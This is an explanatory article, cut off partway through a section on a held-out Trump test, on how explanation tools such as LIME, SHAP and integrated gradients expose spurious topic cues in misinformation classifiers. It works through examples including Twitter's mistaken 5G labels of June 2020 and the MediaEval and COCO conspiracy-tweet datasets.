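# Using explanation tools to find and remove spurious cues in misinformation classifiers

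## How a classifier comes to rely on topic words, and how an explainer shows it

A misinformation classifier is a program that reads a text, such as a news article or social media post, and outputs a label such as fake or real, or a probability that the text is fake. People post far more than human fact-checkers can read, so researchers have published hundreds of papers on these classifiers, many prompted by the 2016 US presidential election or the COVID-19 pandemic. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) surveyed 248 well-cited papers in the field. Of those that gave performance figures, about 70% reported accuracy above 80% on at least one task. However, social media companies still rely mostly on user reports and human moderators to identify misinformation.

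A classifier can come to rely on topic words partly because it can score well without any information about whether claims are true. If most posts about 5G in its training data are labeled fake, the word "5G" predicts the label well, and a classifier that relies on it will do well on similar data. But it will also flag an accurate report about a new 5G mast. Explanation tools, or explainers, estimate how much each word contributed to a verdict, and developers use them to find and remove this kind of reliance.

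### From labelled texts to word weights

Training starts from labelled texts. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) follow the usual method in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*. They used the ISOT dataset, which holds 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that Wikipedia or the American fact-checking outlet PolitiFact had flagged as unreliable. They put 63% of the articles into a training set, 7% into a validation set for choosing settings and 30% into a test set. They kept the 20,000 most frequent words, cut or padded every article to 750 words, and gave each word a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for a neural network to process. The network's last step is a sigmoid, a function that converts any raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly computes the probabilities for a batch of 64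 articles, compares them with the labels, and shifts every number in the network slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The logit is the raw score before the sigmoid. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 to about 0.88, and a logit of 3.5 to about 0.97.

The effect of training on a topic word is easiest to follow in a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, gives each word a weight, and adds up the weights of the words present to get the logit. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For a text that contains a given word, the slope of this error with respect to the word's weight is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the predicted probability of fake and *y* is 1 for a fake text and 0 for a real one. Each fake text containing "5G" therefore raises the word's weight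 in proportion to 1 − *p*, and each real one lowers it in proportion to *p*. The weight stops changing when these effects cancel, which happens when the average predicted probability over all the 5G texts equals the share of them labeled fake.

Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 posts mentioning 5G are fake. The trained classifier will then give posts containing "5G" an average probability of 0.95 of being fake. If no other word separates fake posts from real ones, and the score without any words is 0, the weight of "5G" settles at the natural logarithm of 950/50, or about 2.9. This weight depends only on the counts of fake and real posts, regardless of what the posts claim.

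A neural network takes word order into account, so it could in principle separate "5G causes coronavirus" from "5G does not cause coronavirus". But a network that responds only to the topic already has a low training error on such data. Denials and routine news about masts are rare in it, so misclassifying them adds little to the error, and training does little to correct these mistakes.

### Why subjects and labels go together

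Fact-checkers pick claims that are spreading and look doubtful, so a subject that attracts rumours enters the data mainly through its false claims, while the many accurate posts about it never get a label. The true texts then have to come from somewhere else. Xiao and Mayer found that 44% of the papers that classify whole articles reused public datasets released years earlier. The rest built their own, by paying crowdworkers to write false texts, by altering true articles, or by combining articles from authoritative outlets with articles from satire sites. Each of these methods gives one class distinctive features. In ISOT, the real articles are under two subject headings, world news and politics news, and the fake ones are under six others.

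A classifier can rely on words that have nothing to do with subject matter. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in a well-known collection of online discussion posts. It was right on 94% of the test messages, but it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

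An ordinary test does not reveal this reliance on topic words, because the test texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts. Developers make a random split, setting some texts aside without regard to topic, source or date, so any link between "5G" and the label in the training texts also appears in the test texts. Many studies narrow the test further. According to Xiao and Mayer, 42% of the article-level papers picked one or more stories, such as the 2016 election or the Boston Marathon bombing, trained a classifier on articles about them, and tested it on other articles about the same stories. That procedure measures how well a classifier sorts a closed collection. It reveals little about how the classifier would handle breaking news, where a platform would most want help and nobody has labelled anything yet.

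Xiao and Mayer also reran a neural network published in 2021. It scored 99.5% on ISOT and 52.1% on a set of 804 articles about the Syrian war. They then collected 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from the *New York Times*, all presumably true, and the network classified 72.7% and 67.3% of them as real, respectively. They falsified half of each set by changing proper nouns, negating verbs and altering statistics, but kept the style the same. Accuracy on these mixed sets was 50.7% and 49.2%, about chance. They attribute much of the problem to the house style of Reuters, the source of every true article in training. That is plausible, but their figures support it only weakly. They report that the network misclassified every unaltered Reuters article in the mixed set, which is inconsistent with 72.7% accuracy on the originals, since those articles made up half of them. The near-chance result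 does not depend on that detail, and it shows that the network could not use the changed facts to tell false articles from true ones.

### What makes a cue spurious

A spurious cue is a feature of the text, such as a topic word or a name, that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make a claim true or false. A shortcut is a classifier's learned reliance on a spurious cue. A cue can exist in the data without the classifier learning a shortcut. For example, a dataset may be full of 5G rumours, but a particular classifier trained on it may give the word "5G" hardly any weight.

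Taken strictly, this definition covers nearly everything that a text classifier can use. Whether phone masts spread a virus depends on masts and viruses, and a sentence about them can read much the same whether it is true or false. Xiao and Mayer know of nothing in the meaning of a statement that reliably shows it to be misinformation. Every article-level method in their survey relied on a proxy instead, such as sentiment, genre, writing style or closeness to a known rumour. Some researchers hold that false texts carry lasting signs, such as emotional language and a smaller vocabulary. They may be right, but emotional wording does not make a claim false, and a careful liar can avoid it. In the one article-level paper in the survey that tested its method in an adversarial setting, the accuracy of style-based detection fell from above 80% to about 50%.

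So topic words and stylistic habits differ in degree, according to how widely their link to falsehood is likely to hold. Emotional language may well appear in next year's rumours too, since it has something to do with why people write and share them. The link between "5G" and falsehood comes from one episode and one way of collecting posts, so it fails for accurate posts that mention 5G, such as a phone company's coverage map.

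Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the classifier's purpose. A team that wants to send every post about the 5G rumour to a human reviewer can reasonably rely on the word "5G", because the reviewer makes the actual decision. The same classifier would be unacceptable on a platform that automatically prints warnings under posts. An explainer can therefore show that a word influences the model's output, but a person has to judge whether the cue is spurious.

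### How explainers put a number on each word

An explainer is a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a trained classifier's output. This estimate is called the word's attribution, and it is positive if the word pushes the output towards fake and negative if it pushes it towards real. (Some papers use the opposite signs. Siwek and colleagues coded real as 1, so their positive attributions point towards real.) A bag-of-words model hardly needs an explainer, because anyone can read its weights directly. But many classifiers are built on BERT, a language model with up to about 340 million adjustable numbers, and nobody can read a word's influence from those.

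Several explainers submit altered texts to the classifier and record its outputs without examining its internal workings. This makes them easy to add to a system already in use. In *New explainability method for BERT-based model in fake news detection*, Szczepański, Pawlicki and colleagues (2021) added two of them to an existing classifier without retraining it. Their add-on needs only the text, the classifier's prediction function and its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces a network can process.

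One of the two was LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It deletes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does. For a text with *d* different words, it draws a number *s* between 1 and *d*, picks *s* of the words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. It makes 5,000 such copies by default and records the classifier's probability for each. Every copy then gets a weight according to its closeness to the full text:

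$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The weight depends only on the share of words deleted, and the width ν controls how quickly it falls as that share grows. The last step fits a linear formula to the records, with a constant and one slope per word, that minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors. The slopes are the attributions. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME works as intended in a simple case. If a model only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME gives that word a slope of 1 and every other word 0, up to sampling noise.

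SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, takes its attributions from game theory. The Shapley value was invented to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the words are the players and the classifier's score is the payout. If *N* is the set of all *n* words in the text, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only the words in the subset *S* remain, the attribution of word *i* is

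$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the word's marginal effect, the change in score when it is added to the words already present. The fraction in front weights these effects so that the sum is their average over all the orders in which the words could be added one at a time. Two properties of this average are useful for finding shortcuts. The attributions add up exactly to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty one, and a word that never changes the score, whichever other words are present, gets exactly 0.

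A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so for anything longer than a headline the software estimates the attributions from a sample of subsets. For articles of up to 750 words, Siwek and colleagues used only 100 masked copies of each article for SHAP, compared with about 1,000 altered copies for LIME. Most classifiers cannot accept a text with gaps, so computing *f*(*S*) also requires choosing what to put in place of the missing words, and this choice can change the attributions. Lundberg and Lee average over what the missing parts might typically have been, while software for text often inserts a blank symbol.

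Integrated gradients takes another route and needs access to the inside of the network. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly, and the obvious idea is to compute it for each word's embedding. It fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat: at any point on the flat part the gradient is 0, although the input was entirely responsible for the rise. A classifier that is already certain a post is fake can be in the same position with regard to "5G". Their remedy starts from a neutral baseline *x*′, for text usually embeddings made up of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, accumulating the gradients of the output *F* along the way:

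$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A word's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding, and the attributions of all the words again sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Usually 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough, and a developer can check the accuracy by comparing the sum of the attributions with that difference. In one of the first trials of the method, Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the name "charles" was a spurious trigger for yes-or-no questions.

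### The arithmetic for one post

Take a post with three words that matter, "5G", "coronavirus" and "study", and an invented classifier that scores it in logits towards fake. The empty text scores 0. "5G" alone scores 2 and "coronavirus" alone scores 1. Together they score 4, one more than their separate scores add up to, as could happen if the pair was typical of conspiracy posts in the training data. "Study" always subtracts 0.5. There are eight possible versions of the post:

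| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| study | −0.5 |
| coronavirus | 1 |
| coronavirus, study | 0.5 |
| 5G | 2 |
| 5G, study | 1.5 |
| 5G, coronavirus | 4 |
| 5G, coronavirus, study | 3.5 |

A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when the words are added one at a time in every possible order. In half of the orders, "5G" comes before "coronavirus" and adds 2. In the other half, it comes after and adds 3, because it also adds the bonus for the pair. The average is 2.5. By the same reasoning, "coronavirus" adds 1 or 2 and gets 1.5, and "study" gets −0.5. The three values sum to 3.5, the score of the full post.

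We can now fit LIME's straight-line formula to the eight versions, counting each equally. Because the set is balanced, the slope of a word is the average score of the four versions that contain it minus the average of the four that do not. For "5G" that is 2.75 − 0.25 = 2.5. For "coronavirus" it is 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5, and for "study" 1.25 − 1.75 = −0.5. These slopes match the Shapley values. The fit is not perfect, because a straight-line formula cannot represent a bonus that depends on a pair of words. Its constant is −0.25, so it predicts 3.25 for the full post, while the classifier gives 3.5.

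The methods agree partly because the example is simple. An unweighted fit yields the Banzhaf value from game theory. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives the formulas for both the Banzhaf and Shapley values. Both average a word's marginal effects, but the Banzhaf value counts every subset equally, while the Shapley value counts every order equally. Both divide a bonus that requires two words equally between them. If a bonus of 1 required all three words, the Shapley value would give each word 1/3, and the unweighted fit would give each 1/4.

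LIME as people actually run it does not count the versions equally. At its default width the full post has a weight of 1, each version with one word missing 0.76, each version with two missing 0.24, and the empty text about 0.0003. Fitting the same eight scores with these weights moves the slopes:

| Method | 5G | coronavirus | study | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
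| LIME, equal weights | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| LIME, default weights | 2.77 | 1.77 | −0.49 | 4.05 |
| Deleting one word from the full post | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

Versions close to the full post now dominate the fit, and most of them still contain "coronavirus". Deleting "5G" from one that does lowers the score by 3 rather than 2, because the bonus disappears too. The slope of "5G" therefore moves towards 3, and the slope of "coronavirus" towards 2. When the width is very small, the fit matches the last row of the table, where the bonus counts twice and the sum exceeds the score by 1. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives the Banzhaf value for a very wide weighting and single deletions for a very narrow one. The slope of "study" also shifts a little, even though the word's effect never varies, because a linear fit cannot capture the pair's bonus, and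 with unequal weights some of the resulting error goes into the slope of a word outside the pair.

Mardaoui and Garreau point out that LIME's software multiplies all distances by 100 before it applies the width, so the nominal default of 25 for text is really 0.25. At that width the weighting is far from flat, as the weights above show. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* instead treats the default for text as close to the wide extreme, which would make the problem negligible. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and in one of their experiments the attribution of the word "came" was negative at a width of 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A developer who finds a suspicious word with LIME should at least check whether it still stands out at a different width.

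Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression gives exact Shapley values with different weights. Their weighting forces the regression to match the scores of the empty text and the full text, here 0 and 3.5, and for a three-word post it weights all the versions in between equally. Integrated gradients also gives 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5 if each word's presence can vary continuously from 0 to 1 and the score is written as 2*g* + *c* + *gc* − 0.5*s*. The two methods can differ on other functions. For the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, whereas Shapley gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

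The size of an attribution also depends on whether the explainer uses probabilities or logits. LIME for text normally uses probabilities, which can make a strong shortcut look modest when the classifier is very confident. Deleting "coronavirus" from the full post lowers the logit by a large amount, from 3.5 to 1.5, but lowers the probability only from 0.97 to 0.82.

### From an odd attribution to a repaired classifier

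An attribution of 2.5 for "5G" in one post is only a reason to look further. Developers who use explainers to repair a classifier work in a loop. They explain single verdicts, aggregate the attributions over the dataset, identify a suspected cue, confirm it with edited texts, repair the classifier, and retest it on different data.

Single explanations are local, meaning that they hold for one text. "5G" may count for a great deal in a post that also mentions the coronavirus and for little in a post about phone contracts. To see the general pattern, a developer computes attributions for hundreds or thousands of texts and ranks the words. The ranking depends on how the attributions are combined. Ribeiro and colleagues add up a word's absolute attributions over all texts and take the square root, which brings frequent words to the top. Averaging over only the texts that contain the word brings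 up rare words with strong effects, such as a name that occurs in a dozen posts and determines how each is classified. Averages of signed attributions can hide a word that pushes towards fake in some texts and towards real in others, so it helps to keep the absolute values as well. Ribeiro and colleagues also provide a procedure for choosing which full texts a person should read. It picks texts one by one to cover as many of the important words as possible with little repetition.

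Reading the ranked words takes judgement, and people are quite good at it once they have an explanation to look at. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After seeing which parts of the pictures the classifier had relied on, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The cue in that test was obvious, and the students knew what a spurious correlation was. A topic word such as "5G" in a fake-news dataset can be harder to judge, because it really is part of what the false posts are about.

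Counterfactual edits can test whether a classifier relies on topic words. A counterfactual edit is a minimal change to a text, such as swapping one name, made to see whether the verdict changes. For example, the developer takes a true sentence like "The council approved three 5G masts", replaces "5G masts" with "phone masts", and compares the misinformation scores. The edited sentence is still true, so the score should barely change. If it drops by two logits on average over a few hundred such pairs, the classifier is relying on the topic word. The developer can also keep the topic and reverse the claim, by changing "5G causes coronavirus" to "5G does not cause coronavirus". This edit should change the score a good deal. A classifier that gives both versions nearly the same high score is responding to the topic.

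Edits of this kind also make up for a weakness of explainers that delete words. Nobody writes posts with half the words missing, and a network's output on such a post may have little to do with its output on normal sentences. Siwek and colleagues raise the same concern about their own comparison of explainers, in which they blanked out the top-ranked words and measured the drop in probability. Blanking out SHAP's top words caused the largest drop in one type of network, while integrated gradients' top words did so in another, and the researchers recommend no single explainer for all purposes. Explainers can also miss a cue that the classifier uses, so it is worth trying edits on words that seem suspicious even when their attributions are small.

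The simplest repair is to delete the offending words from the data and retrain the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on the classifier of Christianity and atheism messages, using crowdworkers with no training in machine learning. Ten workers each saw ten explained messages, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words they thought did not belong. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker, showed each new version to five more people, and then repeated the step, which produced 250 classifiers. With the better method of choosing messages, a chain of three rounds removed about 200 words and took just under 11 minutes. Accuracy on outside data improved, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of the 200 words. Other repairs replace names with general categories, add real texts about the neglected side of a topic, or penalise the classifier during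 training for relying on certain words.

Accuracy on the original messages could not measure the benefit of the workers' changes, because "Posting" remained an excellent predictor there. Ribeiro and colleagues had therefore collected 819 web pages about each of the two subjects, none of which the classifier had been trained on. The original classifier scored 94.0% on its own test set but only 57.3% on these pages, where guessing gives 50%. A version that the researchers had cleaned by hand scored lower on the original test set (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by accuracy on the original test set would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

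The cleaned version still lost almost 20 points between the two datasets. Part of that gap may reflect the difference between discussion posts and web pages, but leftover cues probably account for some of it. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the message headers, the classifier relied instead on the names of people who posted often, and they had to remove those too.

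## 5G: Twitter's mistaken labels of June 2020

The theory that 5G phone networks caused the COVID-19 outbreak appeared on Twitter on January 21, 2020, according to a search of archived tweets about the virus in *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories* (Langguth, Filkuková et al., 2022). Arson attacks on phone masts followed in early April, with 121 in the UK alone by July 2. On May 11, Twitter's blog post *Updating our approach to misleading information* announced warning labels for misleading tweets about COVID-19. In early June the company began labeling tweets that linked the virus to 5G. The label read "Get the facts about COVID-19" and led to a page titled "No, 5G isn't causing coronavirus".

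The label was unreliable from the start. Gizmodo Australia found it on tweets by people who plainly believed that 5G causes COVID-19, but also on sarcastic tweets, and some believers' tweets had no label. Input's *Twitter won't let tweets claiming 5G causes COVID-19 go unchallenged anymore* said any tweet containing "corona" and "5G" was almost guaranteed to get the label. A few users were already testing combinations of words to see what would trigger it.

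On Friday, June 26, users noticed the label on tweets that had nothing to do with the virus. Fox Business' *Twitter apologizes for adding coronavirus fact-check labels to tweets that weren't misleading* gives several examples. The journalist Tim Pool wrote that on a scuba dive "the frequency of my breathing cost me too much oxygen", and the label appeared immediately. Vince Coglianese, an editor, announced that he had started watching the Oxygen television network "with some frequency". Twitter apologised the same day. Digital Trends' *Twitter will refine fact-checking labels on tweets linking COVID-19 to 5G* (2020) reproduces a thread in which the company admitted that some labelled tweets had no misleading content about 5G and COVID-19. Twitter promised "new automated capabilities" to label fewer unrelated tweets, but gave no date.

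### Which words triggered the label

Reports from that day differ on what triggered the label. Lange's *Twitter is now flagging the use of 'oxygen' and 'frequency'* and Fox Business both name the combination of those two words. Vice reported that nearly every tweet mentioning "5G" or "oxygen" got the label, while Gizmodo (2020) reported that a tweet had to mention "5G", "oxygen" and "frequency".

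Two of the labelled tweets help narrow down what triggered the labels. Pool's contained "oxygen" and "frequency" but not "5G", so "5G" was not required. Kelsey Atherton, who writes about defence technology, complained in the other that moderation by algorithm lets companies "suck the oxygen out of" attempts at reform. That tweet contained "5G" and "oxygen" but not "frequency", so "frequency" was not required either. "Oxygen" may have been enough by itself, or it may have needed one of the other two words. Another possibility is that the system added up a score from many words.

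Twitter did not reveal exactly how the labelling process worked, as DW noted. A spokesperson told Fox Business that the company had "prioritized algorithmically labeling" tweets about 5G and COVID-19, and another told Vice that it preferred to label too much rather than too little. The May blog post mentioned only "internal systems" for monitoring content. Lange traced the two words to a claim that 5G is a dangerous frequency that sucks oxygen out of the air, which a petition with more than 114,000 signatures had helped to spread. This origin is plausible, but Twitter did not confirm it, and it fits two different systems. An employee could have typed the words into a list, or a classifier could have learned them from tweets that people had labelled, but only in the second case could they be a learned shortcut.

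Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, studied the labels from outside Twitter, using 18,765 tweets that carried a warning or quoted a tweet that did. Most dated from the end of 2020 and concerned the US election. In one case, a tweet and the comment quoting it both had the COVID-19 label, apparently by mistake, and both contained "oxygen" and either "frequency" or "frequently". Zannettou took this as a sign of automated labelling. Vice reported that the label also spread to tweets that interacted with labelled ones, so the comment may have got it from the tweet it quoted. The case therefore does not establish that the system matched parts of words.

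### What the jokes could establish

The people who wrote these jokes were making counterfactual edits by hand. They kept the suspected words and changed everything else, rather than swapping a single word. The label still appeared when no claim about phone masts or viruses remained, which showed that the system could apply it without such a claim. A handful of examples is enough to establish this, without access to Twitter's software.

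The jokes do not show how often the system was wrong, because people share the attempts that work and the total number of attempts is unknown. Users also saw only whether a label appeared, so they could not tell a tweet that barely qualified from one that the system scored very highly. The system also changed while they were testing it. According to Vice, the mass labelling began before 5 a.m. and had stopped by about noon, after which even tweets that did resemble the conspiracy theory went without labels. If this change was Twitter's fix, it removed false alarms but also missed real cases, and Twitter published no figures for either.

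With access to the system, an explainer could have given a number to every word, including words that nobody had thought to joke about. Suppose that the output is 1 for a label and 0 for none, and take a tweet containing all three words. The Shapley values under four possible rules are:

| Rule for adding the label | 5G | oxygen | frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
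| "oxygen" and "frequency" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "5G" or "oxygen" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "oxygen" with either of the others | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The attributions distinguish these four rules. But a rule requiring both "5G" and "oxygen" would give the same values as the rule in the third row, which requires only one of them, because under either rule each word changes the result in half of the possible orders. Deleting "5G" from the tweet distinguishes these two rules, since the label disappears if both words are required and stays if one is enough. An explainer would therefore have complemented the users' edits without replacing them. If the system was a plain list of words, Twitter's engineers could have read the list without an explainer.

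Mistaken labels can do harm even when the tweets are jokes. *Twitter has apologized for slapping a COVID-19 label on tweets about 5G* (Leskin, 2020) quotes the social media researcher Wasim Ahmed, who feared that the labels would draw attention to the theory and look suspicious to people inclined to believe it. The labels were still on the tweets the following Monday.

### Classifiers trained to separate believers from critics

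The word "5G" is a poor guide to whether a tweet endorses the theory. *COVID-19 and the 5G Conspiracy Theory* reports a hand count of 233 tweets on the subject: 81 linked 5G to the virus, 75 denounced the idea and 77 expressed no view. A system that labelled all 233 would have been right about a third of the time. Langguth and colleagues ran a classifier over a much broader collection of 398,190 tweets about COVID-19 that mentioned 5G, posted up to November 2021, and it put about 5% in the 5G conspiracy class. They warn that it made many errors in both directions, so the figure is rough.

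They had trained that classifier on tweets they labelled by hand, and the same collection supplied the tweets for a public competition in 2020. The competition was run by MediaEval, a benchmark for multimedia research, and asked teams to find the tweets that blamed 5G for the pandemic. *TIB's Visual Analytics Group at MediaEval '20* (Cheema, Hakimov and Ewerth, 2021) reports that 1,128 of the 5,999 development tweets promoted the 5G theory, 698 promoted another conspiracy theory, and 4,173 promoted none. The organisers had picked candidate tweets that mentioned 5G, so the word itself could hardly help a classifier.

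A program that never flagged anything would be right on 81% of these tweets. The official measure was therefore the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which for two classes is

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of tweets the classifier flags correctly and wrongly, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers it leaves unflagged correctly and wrongly. A perfect classifier scores 1, while guessing randomly or giving every tweet the same label scores about 0.

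Cheema and colleagues used a version of BERT pretrained on a large number of tweets about COVID-19. Their best MCC on the official test was 0.61 for two classes and 0.58 for three. In validation, the two-class version classified 89% of tweets correctly, only eight points better than flagging nothing. They also tried replacing variant spellings such as "korona" and "five g" with standard ones, but this worsened results on some splits. The odd spellings may have been a clue to who was writing, though the team did not investigate this.

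Hamid, Sheikh and colleagues (2020), in *Fake News Detection in Social Media using Graph Neural Networks*, entered a bag-of-words model in the same competition. It scored 0.39 on the two-class test, ahead of their own BERT-based model at 0.34. The paper labels these scores "ROC", but an ROC score below 0.5 would be worse than guessing, so they are almost certainly MCC. Word counts therefore carried some information about who endorsed the theory, even with "5G" neutralised. But they also left out a lot of information. The team had deleted common function words before training, and standard lists of these often include "not". Vocabulary can also mislead, as Langguth and colleagues found that words typical of the conspiracy tweets, such as "immunosuppressor", also appeared in tweets mocking them.

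A classifier can do better than this on particular tweets. *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (2020) gives examples from a classifier with separate classes for misinformation and rebuttals. A tweet presenting the virus as a cover for installing 5G received a probability of 0.63 for misinformation. Another, asking how people could seriously believe that the government was using 5G to kill them, received 0.13 for misinformation and 0.77 for rebuttal. These tweets are illustrations, so they do not show how often the classifier distinguishes the two classes correctly.

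For the 2021 competition, the organisers added other COVID-19 conspiracy theories and explicitly distinguished promoting a theory from discussing it. *COCO* (Langguth, Schroeder and colleagues, 2023) describes the full dataset of 3,495 tweets. For each of 12 topics, three annotators marked every tweet as unrelated, as related but not supporting the theory, or as promoting it. A classifier that relied only on topic words would be much more accurate on some topics than on others. On harmful radiation, which includes 5G, 62 tweets promoted the theory and 63 only discussed it, so a classifier that flagged every tweet on the topic would be right about half the time. On theories about a plot to reduce the world's population, the counts were 252 and 56, so the same method would be right 82% of the time.

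The winning team again used a BERT model adapted to COVID-19 tweets. It reached an MCC of 0.72 on whether a tweet promoted or discussed any of the theories, 0.77 on which topics it mentioned, and 0.78 on the two combined. These scores are higher than those of 2020, but the tweets were longer and covered more subjects, so they do not show that anyone had solved the 5G problem. The annotators disagreed on at least one topic in 56% of the tweets, and some of the remaining error must come from this disagreement. Langguth and colleagues expected classifiers based on word counts to perform poorly on this data because believers and critics use similar words. They add that BERT sometimes handles negation poorly, and negation is common in the critics' tweets.

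### "Hoax" and "microchip"

Patel, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability*, draw a much more favourable conclusion from this kind of vocabulary. They trained DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT, on short claims about COVID-19 and on celebrity news. DistilBERT correctly classified 97.7% of the 2,041 COVID-19 test items. LIME and SHAP both gave high importance to "vaccine", "hoax" and "fake", and LIME also picked out "microchip" in some individual texts. The words "study" and "safe" pushed predictions towards "real", an effect more visible in SHAP. The researchers take the agreement between the two explainers as evidence that the classifier's decisions are reliable.

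LIME and SHAP both explain the same classifier, so their agreement is evidence of how it behaves but does not show that the behaviour is sensible. If the classifier had learned only that "microchip" means fake, both explainers would have ranked "microchip" first and agreed even more closely.

The words look reassuring because we associate them with false claims, but people who reject those claims use them too. For example, "hoax" appears in the conspiracy theory that COVID is a hoax, but a fact-check may also call a miracle cure a hoax. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) analyses tweets collected from the hashtags #coronahoax and #virushoax, and its coders still had to separate tweets that affirmed a theory from those that mentioned or criticised it. Langguth and colleagues also found replies to the microchip rumour pointing out that smartphones already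 track people.

Some evidence favours the classifier. On the two datasets combined, a simple model based on word frequencies reached an F1 of 0.68, and DistilBERT reached 0.88. The larger model must therefore have used something beyond the weights of single words, which could be the claims or further cues such as typical phrases. The accuracy figures don't show which, because the test items came from the same collections as the training items. The researchers offer RoBERTa's score of 85.8% on celebrity news as evidence that their method works in other domains, but the training data included 10,000 items from that dataset.

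Edited sentences could show whether a classifier relies on the topic rather than the claim. If it does, it would give "The vaccine does not contain a microchip" nearly the same high score for fake as the claim that the vaccine contains one. A low score for the denial would be encouraging but not sufficient, since the classifier might have learned that "not" usually appears in fact-checks. The test therefore also needs false denials, such as "The vaccine does not prevent any deaths", which should score high.

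*COCO* has real tweets that could serve as an external test. Its topic on controlling people's behaviour, which includes mind control by microchip, has 168 tweets that promote such theories and 167 that only discuss them. Someone could run the trained classifier on these tweets without retraining it and compare the two groups' scores. If the classifier relies on words such as "microchip", the scores will largely overlap.

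## Trump: testing a classifier on a politician left out of its training

To check whether a classifier depends on a topic, developers can keep every text on that topic out of training and then test the classifier on those texts. O'Brien, Latessa and colleagues did this with Donald Trump in *The Language of Fake News* (2018). Their classifier was right on 93.5% of articles about familiar topics. When they trained it without any article containing the word "Trump" and tested it on the articles that did, it was right on 87.7%. They concluded that it had overfitted to topics but had also learned language patterns that carry over to new subjects. The network is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use this kind of test, and later work has made the test's weaknesses easier to see.

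### 244 websites and two newspapers

The fake articles came from Kaggle's *Getting Real About Fake News*, a collection of 12,999 posts from 244 websites. All the sites were on the blacklist of BS Detector, a browser extension that flagged unreliable sources, so articles were labelled fake because of where they appeared. Nobody had checked them one by one, and the compiler warned users not to take the labels as truth. For a master's thesis on the same project, *Machine Learning for Detection of Fake News*, O'Brien (2018) looked the sites up in a second list of dubious sources. Only 479 of about 12,250 articles came from sites that the second list classed as fake news in the narrow sense. Another 2,269 came from conspiracy sites, 1,132 from satire sites and 92 from sites it rated reliable.

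For the real class, the researchers downloaded just over 9,000 articles from the *Guardian* and just over 2,000 from the *New York Times*. The articles were published from October 26 to November 25, 2016, the weeks around the US presidential election. Using the same month for both classes was sensible, since the classifier could otherwise have separated the classes by the events mentioned in the articles.

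A classifier could still have done well by recognising two newspapers. To prevent this, the researchers removed authors, titles, dates, digits, links and stock phrases such as "Share on Facebook". They also deleted every word not in an English spelling dictionary, which cut the vocabulary by about three quarters. After they dropped duplicates and incomplete texts, 8,999 real and 7,401 fake articles remained.

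### Tracing a verdict back to three words

The classifier is a convolutional network, a type that looks for short patterns anywhere in its input. It first turns each word into an embedding of 1,000 numbers, taken from another network that had learned to place words of similar meaning close together. Then it slides 128 filters along the article. Each filter looks at three consecutive words at a time and responds strongly when they resemble the pattern it has learned. An article of 1,000 words, the maximum length, contains 998 such triplets, and the network keeps only the strongest response of each filter:

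$$a_i=\max_{1\le t\le 998}\ \text{ReLU}\bigl(u_i\cdot[x_t,x_{t+1},x_{t+2}]+b_i\bigr)$$

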